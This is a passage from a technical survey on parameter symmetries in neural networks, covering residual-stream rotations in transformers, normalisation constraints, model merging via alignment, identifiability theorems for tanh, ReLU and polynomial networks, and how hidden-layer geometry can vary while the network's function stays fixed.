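MLP units can be reordered, as in any feed-forward network. The smooth nonlinearities that many transformers use, such as GELU, allow neither sign flips nor rescaling. But Llama and Qwen models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the output of a nonlinear "gate" branch by that of a linear branch. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that we can multiply a unit's linear branch by any nonzero factor if we divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. For example, if the gate gives 0.5, the linear branch gives 4 and an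 outgoing weight is 3, the product is 6. Scaling the linear branch by −2 gives 0.5 · (−8) · (−1.5), which is also 6. A factor of −1 only flips the unit's sign, but other factors rescale its axis and so change the geometry of the hidden layer.

### Rotating the residual stream

The changes so far stay inside one layer. A rotation of the residual stream affects the whole network. If an orthogonal matrix G (a rotation or reflection) turns every stream vector h into hG, the weights must change as follows:

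- Matrices that write to the stream, including the token embedding, go from W to WG.
- Matrices that read from the stream, including the unembedding, go from W to GᵀW.

Since GGᵀ is the identity, the rotation of the residual stream cancels out at each layer's input, so queries, keys, values and MLP activations don't change. Inner products between stream vectors don't change either, so the vectors keep their lengths and the angles between them.

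It might seem that each layer could have its own rotation, just as each layer of a feed-forward network can have its own order of units. The skip connection rules this out. Suppose we rotate the stream by G₁ before a block and want it rotated by G₂ afterwards. We can adjust the block's writing weights so that its update F(h) arrives as F(h)G₂. But the skip connection has no weights to adjust, so it passes on hG₁. The sum is

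hG₁ + F(h)G₂, when we need hG₂ + F(h)G₂

These are equal for every h only if G₁ = G₂. For example, let h = (1, 0) and F(h) = (0, 1), so their sum is (1, 1). Rotating only the update by a quarter turn gives (−1, 0), and the sum becomes (0, 0), which is not a rotation of (1, 1). Rotating both gives (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1), which is (1, 1) rotated by a quarter turn.

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives this constraint for a full stack of transformer blocks. Putting an adjustable rotation matrix into each skip connection would free the layers from one another, but the new matrices would add as many parameters as they add freedom. The constraint has a useful consequence for comparing models: if two transformers differ only by a symmetry, the rotation that aligns their residual streams at one depth must also align them at every other depth.

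van Nierop also counts the redundant parameters from the head symmetries and the common rotation. The count is about 1.5 million for the smallest GPT-2, or 1.3 per cent of the model, and 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, or 0.3 per cent. The LLaMA figure is too high because it ignores RoPE, which reduces the attention part from about 168 million to about 85 million. In any case, a small share of the parameters can have a large effect on the activations. The common rotation makes up only about 294,000 of GPT-2's redundant parameters, yet it can change every coordinate of the residual stream at every depth.

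### How normalisation restricts the rotation

A transformer normalises the residual stream before each layer's computation, usually with RMSNorm or LayerNorm, so the rotation must account for this step too. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γᵢ. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but it mixes coordinates that can have different gains, so rotating before applying the gains generally gives a different result from rotating afterwards.

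If h = (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1, and the gains are (2, 1), the output is (2, 1). Rotating h by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), and rotating the output by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12). No gains can turn (0, 1.41) into (0.71, 2.12), because any multiple of zero is zero. A 90-degree rotation does work. It takes h to (−1, 1), and swapping the gains then gives (−1, 2), which is (2, 1) rotated by 90 degrees. This works because a 90-degree rotation sends each axis to another axis, possibly reversed, whereas a 45-degree rotation mixes them.

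LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales, which rules out most sign changes. With gains of one, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). Flipping the second sign of the input gives (3, −1), which also becomes (1, −1), but flipping the second sign of the output would give (1, 1). Flipping both signs works, since (−3, −1) becomes (−1, 1).

Sweeney (2026) proves the general result in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. With the gains kept explicit, an RMSNorm transformer allows every signed permutation of its residual coordinates, and a LayerNorm transformer allows permutations up to one global sign. For RMSNorm, no other rotation or reflection works unless two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer. In the five public models Sweeney checked, single layers contained ties involving up to 345 coordinates, but no two coordinates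 were tied in every layer.

The words "with the gains kept explicit" are important. Li and Shen use the identity

RMSNorm_γ(h) W = RMSNorm₁(h) Diag(γ) W

where RMSNorm₁ has all its gains equal to one and Diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of the old gains. In other words, we can move the gains into the next layer's weights without changing the function. After that, any rotation passes through. LayerNorm needs an extra step that removes the mean from everything written to the stream, which leaves the rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. These are the rotations that van Nierop counts, setting the gains aside.

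A network whose gains all equal one is still an ordinary RMSNorm network, so two RMSNorm networks with the same architecture and function can have residual streams that differ by an arbitrary rotation. This is consistent with Sweeney's smaller group, which describes the changes we can make without disturbing the individual coordinates and is the relevant group for anyone who wants to track or edit "coordinate 17". Models that use one table for both the token embedding and the unembedding are an exception. Absorbing the last gains into the unembedding would make the two tables different, so the restriction from those gains remains.

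The residual stream can also be rescaled without changing the network's function. Li and Shen multiply everything written to it by one positive number, and the next normalisation removes that factor.

### Checks on Llama and Qwen models

Sweeney applied random signed permutations to the weights of released models and measured the largest resulting change in any logit on a few short prompts. The change would be zero in exact arithmetic.

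| Model | Normalisation | Change | Largest logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 0.00010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 0.00007 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RMSNorm | Signed permutation | 0.00013 |
| BERT-base | LayerNorm | Permutation | 0.00002 |
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | Independent sign flips | 105.8 |

The first four differences are rounding errors. The last row is a control in which applying the RMSNorm group to a LayerNorm model destroys the model's outputs.

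The signs also matter in practice. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small set of weight updates, that taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of sentences with 94.5 per cent accuracy. Sweeney then relabelled the base model with a signed permutation and transferred the adapter to it. Accuracy was 94.4 per cent when the transfer used the correct signed permutation, but 52.3 per cent, about the same as with no adapter, when it used the correct permutation without the signs. In four relabelled models, none of the ten residual coordinates that contributed most to the output kept its original number, and undoing the relabelling recovered all ten. A published claim about a particular residual coordinate therefore holds for one copy of the weights, even if many other copies compute the same function.

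### Do separately trained models differ mainly by symmetries?

If two trained networks differed only by a symmetry, undoing it would make their weights equal, and averaging those weights would change nothing. Without that step, the averaged network can compute a different function even when the two originals compute the same one. For example, averaging the weights of the small ReLU network above with those of its reordered copy gives two hidden units that both depend only on x₁. On the input (0, 4), each original outputs 12 and the averaged network outputs 0.

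To compare two trained networks, researchers can use these symmetries to align them, then measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two endpoints, and a barrier near zero is called linear mode connectivity. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that nearly all networks trained by gradient descent are connected in this way once their units are suitably reordered. The same year, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced Git Re-Basin, a set of practical methods for finding such reorderings. One of them, weight matching, searches for the order of one network's units that brings its weights closest to the other's. Researchers have used methods of this kind to find low-loss paths between separately trained small networks.

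Large transformers have turned out to be harder. Li and Shen tested pairs of separately trained models with the same architecture, using vision transformers (ViT) and Pythia, a family of open language models. They extended weight matching to the transformer symmetries described above and compared it with Theus and colleagues' learned matching, which adjusts the symmetry transformations to minimise the loss along the line. The original method transforms only one model and leaves out the changes inside each attention head. Li and Shen added those changes and a more stable way to search for rotations, then tried transforming either one model or both. The table gives the loss barriers.

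| Alignment before averaging | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching, Theus and colleagues' method | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching, Li and Shen's method, one model | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Learned matching, Li and Shen's method, both models | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely lowers the barrier, while learned matching removes most of it. A barrier of 0.23 means that the averaged model at the worst point on the line gives the correct next token about 21 per cent less probability, in the geometric mean, than the two originals do. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

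Li and Shen achieved most of their improvement on Theus and colleagues' method when they transformed only one model. Transforming both adds no freedom, because a transformation of one model could achieve the same result. The barrier's further drop in the last row must therefore come from easier optimisation, and some of the remaining barrier may also come from the search failing to find the best alignment. However, two networks with real internal differences could still have a low barrier, because learned matching selects from millions of possible rotations and head transformations to make the averaged models work, and this doesn't require the aligned weights to be equal.

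Tran and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They reset parts of trained transformers to random weights, retrained those parts with different seeds, and matched the retrained models by their weights. The models connected reliably when only the first attention layer was reset. When the full model was reset, they connected only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or three large text datasets. Tran and colleagues' method doesn't use the loss to find the alignment, and Li and Shen's results show that such methods can do badly on large models, so the two papers' results may be compatible. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no way to certify that a matching is the best one.

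Comparing activations avoids some of this difficulty. Sweeney fitted maps between the residual streams of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate training runs, and tested them on held-out text. The best signed permutation did worse than predicting the average activation. A rotation explained 15 per cent of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47 per cent. The two models compute different functions, so their activations need not match. But if the models differed mainly by a symmetry, the rotation should have done almost as well as the linear map, and both should have explained nearly all the variance.

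## When a network's function determines its weights

Reordering a layer's units never changes what a network computes, and neither does flipping their signs or rescaling them where the nonlinearity allows it. For some networks, these are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function, so the exact function determines every weight, and therefore every hidden layer, up to these symmetries. This result requires much stronger assumptions than the theorem about output embeddings, but it also establishes far more.

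### Poles of tanh networks

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they can differ only in the order and signs of their hidden units. A network of this type is minimal if no network of the same type with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

Charles Fefferman extended the idea to deep tanh networks in 1994. According to Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Fefferman's method was to study the function's singularities. On real inputs tanh is smooth, but on complex inputs it has poles, which are points where it goes to infinity. With one input x, the unit c·tanh(ax + b) has its nearest poles at

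x = −b/a ± iπ/(2|a|)

and the strength of each pole (its residue) is c/a. Take 3·tanh(2x + 1), whose nearest poles are at −0.5 ± 0.785i, with strength 1.5. The height 0.785 gives |a| = 2, and the other two numbers then leave only (a, b, c) = (2, 1, 3) or (−2, −1, −3), which is the sign flip. If there are several units, the poles closest to the real line belong to the unit with the largest |a|, so we can identify that unit, subtract it and repeat.

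In a deeper network, a second-layer unit receives a sum of first-layer outputs. Near a first-layer pole, this sum goes to infinity and takes infinitely many values at which tanh has a pole. The second layer's poles therefore accumulate around those of the first, which shows which poles belong to which layer. By Fefferman's theorem, the network's function determines the number of layers, their widths and the weights, provided the weights avoid certain special values.

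### Kinks of ReLU networks

The structure of a ReLU network is visible in the graph of its function. A unit c·ReLU(ax + b) produces a kink at x = −b/a, where the slope changes by c|a|. For example,

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 9)

is flat up to x = 1, has slope 2 between 1 and 3, and has slope −1 after that. Any network that computes f with two hidden units must have one kink at each of these points, with slope changes of 2 and −3. It remains to find the side on which each unit is active, because ReLU(1 − x) has the same kink as ReLU(x − 1). Reversing the first unit would make the slope on the far left −2, reversing the second would make it 3, and reversing both would make it 1. The actual slope there is 0, so f determines both units up to order and scale.

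A coincidence in the weights can spoil this. If the slope changes are 2 and −2, then

2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 3) = 2·ReLU(1 − x) − 2·ReLU(3 − x) + 4

and the output bias can supply the 4. At x = 0 the hidden activations are (0, 0) in one network and (1, 3) in the other. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call weights generic if they avoid coincidences of this sort. Almost all weights are generic.

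With two inputs, the kinks lie along lines in the plane. A first-layer unit's line is straight, while a second-layer unit's line bends wherever it crosses a visible first-layer line, because the first-layer unit switches on there and changes what the second-layer unit receives. Where lines from different layers cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. Grillo and Montúfar use these crossings to work out the order of the layers. With a single input there are no crossings to use, and a hidden layer with one unit causes a similar problem for the layers after it.

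For special weights, even the order of the layers can be ambiguous. The function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)) has kinks along three rays that meet at the point (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that compute it, and in each one the first layer produces a different ray. On the input (3, 1) all three output −1, but their first-layer activations are (3, 1), (4, 1) and (2, 0).

### An open set of identifiable ReLU networks

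Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem is that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units has a nonempty open set of identifiable weight settings. A setting is identifiable if any other setting of the same architecture that computes the same function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling of hidden units. Because the set is open, sufficiently small changes to the weights stay inside it.

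Earlier results ruled out fewer alternatives. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that some networks whose layers never widen are unique among generic weight settings. Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction method, from the same year, gives uniqueness only among networks that meet its geometric conditions. Grillo and Montúfar rule out every alternative by constructing networks in which the kinks of each layer cross those of the next. At least one unit per layer stays active throughout the region they study, so the crossings remain visible in the network's output. This makes the weights unique among generic settings. The non-generic settings produce only a lower-dimensional set of functions, which one can avoid by shrinking the open set.

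The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not weight settings. The paper also finds a second open set of weight settings where identifiability fails. It exists in networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer including the output, and at least four units in the last hidden layer. Two units in that last hidden layer receive positive inputs for every network input, so their ReLUs have no effect and the pair acts as a linear map. As with two linear layers in a row, we can mix the two units with any invertible matrix close to the identity without changing the function.

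These networks are still minimal, because no network of the same depth can compute the same function with fewer units in some layer and no more in any other. So deleting redundant units is not always enough to make a ReLU network identifiable, although it is enough for Sussmann's tanh networks.

### How often identifiability fails

For one family of architectures there is an exact test. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two units and is no wider than the input. They prove that a generic network of this kind is non-identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

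- Some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on and acts linearly.
- One first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, while all the other weights into the second layer, and all its biases, are negative.

In the last case, the second layer hides a first-layer kink. For example,

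ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 2) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₂) − 3)

Both sides are zero unless x₁ is above 2, and beyond that point the extra 1 cancels. The first-layer kink can therefore move from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = −1 without changing the output. On the inputs (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0), the left network's first layer gives (0, 0) both times, while the right network's gives (0.5, 0) and (1, 0). No map, linear or not, can turn the left network's first layer into the right network's, because it would have to send the same point, (0, 0), to two different values.

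Since the test depends only on signs, we can calculate the share of weight settings that pass it. With n₁ and n₂ units in the two hidden layers, the share is (1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁·2^(−(n₁+1)n₂), which lies within the simpler bounds that Gegenfurtner and colleagues give.

| Units in first hidden layer | Units in second hidden layer | Share identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 53% |
| 10 | 10 | 99% |
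| 10 | 1,000 | 38% |

A wider second layer is more likely to contain a unit whose incoming weights and bias all have the same sign. These figures rest on the assumption that every pattern of signs is equally likely. Training may favour some patterns, so the figures don't measure how many trained networks are identifiable.

Checking two layers at a time can't always show whether a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which the first two form an identifiable pair, and so do the last two, but the whole network is not identifiable. The second layer has negative weights, so its outputs can't exceed its biases. Suppose these outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a third-layer unit computes ReLU(5 − y) from one of them. On its own, this unit has a kink at y = 5, but in the network y never exceeds 1, so the unit is always on. If all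 the third-layer units behave this way, they can be mixed like the pair of linear units above.

### Polynomial networks

Usevich and colleagues study networks whose activation function is a power, such as squaring. They call an architecture finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights (all except a set of volume zero), only finitely many weight settings compute the same function, counting settings that differ only by reordering or rescaling neurons as one. They prove that a deep architecture is finitely identifiable if each pair of adjacent layers is still finitely identifiable after its input width is reduced to that of the narrowest layer up to that point.

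A small case shows what identifiability depends on here. Take two hidden units that square their inputs and a single output that adds the squares. Then

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

so the output doesn't show whether the units compute x₁ and x₂ or their sum and difference. Any other rotation would work as well. A second output that weights the two squares differently removes the ambiguity, and so does cubing instead of squaring. In general, higher powers make identifiability easier to guarantee.

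Single powers are rather special activation functions. In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) consider polynomial activations of high degree with generic coefficients, in networks without biases. They settle the question of identifiability for networks with one hidden layer and for deeper networks whose activation degree increases from layer to layer. Their result for the remaining deep networks depends on an unproved conjecture.

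### Equivariant layers

Identifiability also constrains how hidden layers represent symmetries in the data. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. For instance, an image autoencoder, which reproduces its input, should return a mirrored image when given one. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if an equivariant network is identifiable, perhaps after inactive or duplicate units are removed, then each of its layers is equivariant too.

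If we build the mirroring of the input into an equivariant network's first-layer weights and undo it in the last layer's, the new weights compute the same function as the old ones. By identifiability, the two sets of weights differ only by a symmetry, which for a tanh network means reordering units and flipping signs. Mirroring an image therefore only reorders the hidden units and flips some of their signs.

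Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 images, with either tanh or GELU as the first nonlinearity. In the second half of training, they added a penalty that encouraged the whole function to respect left-right mirroring. Then, using random noise as images, they fitted a linear map from the activations on an image to those on its mirror image. The table gives the map's median relative error on fresh noise.

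| Network | Where measured | Tanh | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | After the first nonlinearity | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | After the next linear map | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| Classifier | After the first nonlinearity | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| Classifier | After the next linear map | 0.054 | 0.064 |

In the tanh networks, many first-layer filters came in mirrored pairs, some with the sign reversed, much as the theorem predicts. GELU networks can avoid this arrangement because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. Two units with opposite incoming weights can therefore preserve a signal exactly, but the next linear map must subtract one unit's output from the other's to recover it. This explains why the GELU errors fall so much after that map.

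### How far real networks meet the premises

The ReLU theorem compares weight settings of a single architecture. It would be false across architectures, since we can always insert an extra ReLU layer that copies the previous layer's activations, which are never negative and so pass through ReLU unchanged. But the function does partly constrain depth. Grillo and Montúfar show that, for an open set of weights, no shallower network with generic weights can compute the same function, however wide it is.

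A more serious obstacle is that most earlier theorems assume we know the function exactly on the whole input space, or at least on an open region of it, as Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc point out in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*. Their own tests need only a finite list of inputs. The tests compute the rank of certain matrices, which often shows whether a small change to the weights, other than a rescaling, would leave the outputs on that list unchanged. They can't rule out a very different set of weights with the same outputs. Language models don't meet even the open-region assumption, because their inputs are sequences of tokens, and there are no inputs between one token and the next where we could look for a kink in the function.

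These theorems also provide little information about networks whose outputs are only nearly equal. A unit with an outgoing weight of 0.001 has a kink that is detectable in the exact function, but on ordinary inputs the unit could compute almost anything without noticeably affecting the output. The approximate versions of the output-embedding theorem have the same limitation for directions that barely affect the logits. A guarantee that close outputs imply close weights is called inverse stability. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe one such result for ReLU networks, which covers a single hidden layer and requires knowing the function on a whole domain.

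Large trained networks also tend to be overparameterised, so they may contain the redundant units that these theorems exclude. A result that holds on a nonempty open set of weights covers a positive volume, but that may be a tiny part of the weight space. The tanh and power-activation results cover almost all weights in the architectures they apply to, whereas Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set for deep ReLU networks as an open question.

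None of these theorems covers a full transformer. Shahverdi and colleagues report that deep attention networks are known to be identifiable only when each layer has a single head and no softmax, and that the question is open for deep networks with ordinary attention. Their own theory leaves out skip connections, which make identifiability harder to achieve. With skip connections, a block that outputs zero passes the residual stream on unchanged, so the same architecture can behave like networks of several depths.

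## One function, many hidden geometries

The uniqueness theorems of the previous section do not cover networks with redundant units. Two recent papers work out how much the geometry of these networks' hidden activations can vary while the function stays the same. Both concentrate on networks with a single hidden layer and describe its geometry by the similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs.

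In a network of this kind, the hidden layer is also the output embedding, so the theorem about output embeddings applies to it. The theorem fixes the layer only up to a linear map, which can change angles and distances, and does not constrain directions that have no effect on the output.

### Linear networks

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks that compute W₂W₁x and minimise the squared error on some training data. As before, we can insert an invertible matrix Q after the first layer and undo it with Q⁻¹ in the second. This generally changes the similarity matrix unless Q is a rotation or reflection.

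Suppose a network has to copy a two-dimensional input, and its training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If both weight matrices are the identity, the hidden activations for the two inputs are at right angles. Multiplying the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but the hidden activations become (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is now 99/101, or about 0.98, so by this measure the two inputs look almost identical in the hidden layer.

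The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. If the correct output is x₁, two hidden units could compute x₁ + 5x₂ and x₂, with outgoing weights of 1 and −5. The x₂ terms cancel in the output, even though they dominate the hidden layer.

Braun and colleagues derive a formula for every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest training error. They then single out three narrower groups of solutions that each minimize some quantity.

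| Solutions | Quantity minimised | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique |

Here "size" means the sum of the squared entries. In the last two groups, the training data determine the similarity matrix, though the hidden activations can still rotate. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. In the first two groups, the similarity matrix depends on the network's particular weights, and they call these representations task-agnostic.

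They demonstrate the difference with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable). They find a general solution that gives correct outputs even though its table of hidden activations forms a picture of an elephant. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, by contrast, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar hidden activations.

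Two networks can also have the same hidden layer but compute different functions, since changing only W₂ changes the function without affecting the hidden layer. This is compatible with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, which proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. That result concerns the information a layer preserves for a task, whereas Braun and colleagues are concerned with the function a network computes with its own outgoing weights.

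### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues considered whether a task-specific geometry makes a network more robust, which could explain why a network would have one when the same function allows nearly any geometry. They first added random noise to the inputs. The resulting error depends on W₁ and W₂ only through their product, so robustness to input noise favours a small overall map but does not constrain the hidden geometry. Good performance on a second dataset does not constrain it either, for the same reason.

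Noise in the weights is different. Errors in W₁ pass through W₂, so large outgoing weights amplify them, and errors in W₂ multiply the hidden activations, so large activations amplify those. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant

where X contains the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This is the quantity that minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise, so they alone are the most robust to weight noise, and their similarity matrix is unique. In the copying example, the first two terms add up to 6 for the network with identity matrices and about 203 for the stretched one. The lowest possible total is about 5.7, which we get by shrinking the first network's hidden activations by 16 per cent and enlarging its outgoing weights to compensate. The two inputs' activations stay at right angles.

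These theorems identify the robust solutions but don't show that training reaches them, a question Braun and colleagues set aside. Their experiments with ReLU networks suggest that the trade-off isn't limited to linear networks. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. They then rescaled units, duplicated units or added units with no outgoing weight, none of which changes the function. When noise was added to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals, though duplication did less harm because the copies' errors partly averaged out.

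They also reshaped one trained network's hidden activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted digit for any training image. This is weaker than the linear result because the predicted probabilities could change.

### Three operations on hidden units

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, hold the function exactly fixed on all possible inputs. Their networks have one hidden layer of nonlinear units:

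f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The similarity matrix is a sum with one term per unit. If vⱼ lists unit j's activations on the chosen inputs, its term is the table of products vⱼvⱼᵀ. Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries described earlier, including those of redundant units, affect the hidden layer through just three operations and their inverses:

- Addition brings in new units whose effects on the output cancel, and each adds its own table to the sum.
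- Duplication copies a unit and divides its outgoing weight between the copies, so the sum includes its table more than once.
- Scaling multiplies a unit's activations by a factor α, which multiplies its table by α².

For ReLU networks, the similarity matrix can be split into an essential part and an auxiliary part. The essential part comes from units whose kinks appear in the function, and every network that these symmetries can produce has at least one unit at each of those kinks. The auxiliary part comes from the other units, whose kinks cancel or whose outgoing weights are zero. Rescaling can multiply each unit's contribution to the matrix by any positive number, so the function determines which kinks must be represented but not how much each one contributes to the geometry.

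These operations preserve linear alignment better than they preserve the similarity matrix. In a tanh network, for example, every unit of the minimal version also appears in the larger ones, up to scale. Linear regression from the larger hidden layer to the smaller one would therefore fit perfectly, although regression in the other direction could fail. This is not guaranteed in ReLU networks, because ReLU(−z) has the same kink as ReLU(z) and can replace it.

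### Six small networks for one task

Theiss and colleagues illustrate all this with XOR ("exclusive or"), a task with four inputs, (±1, ±1). The correct label is 1 if the two signs differ and 0 if they match. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units from random starting weights, and 296 reached almost zero loss. These fell into six types, which form two families. In one family, with 140 networks, the output depends only on x₂ − x₁, and in the other, with 156, it depends only on x₁ + x₂. Here is one network from each family, rescaled to give whole numbers, where a positive output means label 1:

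A(x) = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1
B(x) = −2·ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 1

| Input | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 2, 4 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −1 |

Theiss and colleagues compare two similarity matrices by correlating their off-diagonal entries. For A and B the correlation is −0.03, so training on the same task produced two almost unrelated geometries. But A and B agree only on the four training inputs. At (0, 0), A outputs −1 and B outputs 1, so this pair doesn't yet show that one function can have unrelated geometries.

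To see that, add B's second unit to A with an outgoing weight of zero. A's function stays the same however much we scale the new unit up, but its similarity matrix moves towards B's:

| Scale of the added unit | Correlation with B |
|---|---|
| No added unit | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

The enlarged network computes exactly the same function as the original A, but at a scale of 10 their similarity matrices have a correlation of only −0.02. The enlarged network's matrix almost perfectly matches that of B, which computes a different function.

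### More units, more possible geometries

The reference matrix can also come from another source, such as recordings of brain activity, although a network can't always be made to match it. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and similar activations, each extra hidden unit widens the range of correlations that a fixed function allows, until it reaches a maximum. That maximum depends on the activation, the reference matrix and the inputs used for the comparison, but not on the function. Theiss and colleagues therefore doubt that harder tasks are enough to make the hidden representations of wide networks alike.

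If the inputs are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), the range extends arbitrarily close to −1 and 1. For P inputs, this takes at most

P(P − 1)/2 − 1

units beyond the minimum that the function requires. With 10 inputs, that is 45 − 1 = 44.

The number 44 is one less than the number of pairs that ten inputs form. Because the inputs are affinely independent, we can build a ReLU unit that responds equally to any two of them and not to the other eight. Its only off-diagonal contribution to the similarity matrix is to that pair's entry, so by scaling one such unit for each pair, we can copy any reference that has no negative entries. Correlation ignores a constant added to every entry, so we can first shift the reference until its smallest entry is zero, and that pair then needs no unit. The remaining 44 units have no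 outgoing weights, so we can scale them all up until they outweigh the rest of the matrix without changing the network's output. If we reverse the signs in the reference before we start, the correlation with the original reference is near −1.

Dependent inputs can restrict the range of correlations a network can have with a reference. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and in the reference the two outer inputs are similar to each other but not to the middle one. A ReLU unit that is active at −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, where its activation is the average of its activations at the other two inputs. As a result, a ReLU network of any width cannot have a positive correlation with this reference.

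With 1,000 inputs, the formula allows for up to 499,499 extra units, far more than a typical layer has. Imitating another network takes fewer, because if the reference comes from a layer of L units with the same activation, L extra units are enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1. The inputs needn't be independent in this case.

Training won't necessarily produce any of these constructions. While a unit's outgoing weight is zero, the loss gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent wouldn't scale the unit up. Large activations in auxiliary units seem more likely to come from large random starting weights than from training.

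### Choosing the smallest weights

One way to remove this freedom is to choose, among equivalent networks of a given width, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the product of its incoming and outgoing weights unchanged, but it changes the sum of their squares. Weights of 12 and 3 have squares that add up to 153, while weights of 6 and 6 have the same product and squares that add up to 72. Minimising the sum therefore fixes each unit's scale. It also eliminates the auxiliary part, since auxiliary units add to the sum without helping to compute the function. Each kink then has a weight in the remaining similarity matrix proportional to its strength in the function.

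Theiss and colleagues prove that this similarity matrix is unique, and stays the same as the network gets wider, under two conditions:

- Units at the essential kinks can produce the whole function without partly cancelling each other at any one kink. The function |x| + 5x fails this test, because its single kink would require 6·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(−x).
- The linear parts of the essential units, meaning the z/2 in ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, are linearly independent. Reversing a unit changes the sign of its linear part, so independence allows only one combination of orientations to give the correct function.

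A tent-shaped function breaks the second condition:

max(0, 1 − |x|) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
max(0, 1 − |x|) = ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x)

The linear parts cancel in both versions. At x = 2, the hidden activations are (3, 2, 1) in the first and (0, 0, 0) in the second. Once we balance the incoming and outgoing weights, both versions reach the minimum sum of squares, about 9.7. Networks with three to five units therefore have two possible geometries, and those with six or more have a continuous range between the two.

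All six types of XOR solution meet both conditions, so each has a unique minimum-weight geometry. But this rule doesn't distinguish A from B, because they are mirror images, with B(x₁, x₂) = −A(x₁, −x₂), and have the same sum of squares. Weight decay, a common training penalty, pushes this sum down, but training must also reduce the loss, and a trained network may not reach the minimum.

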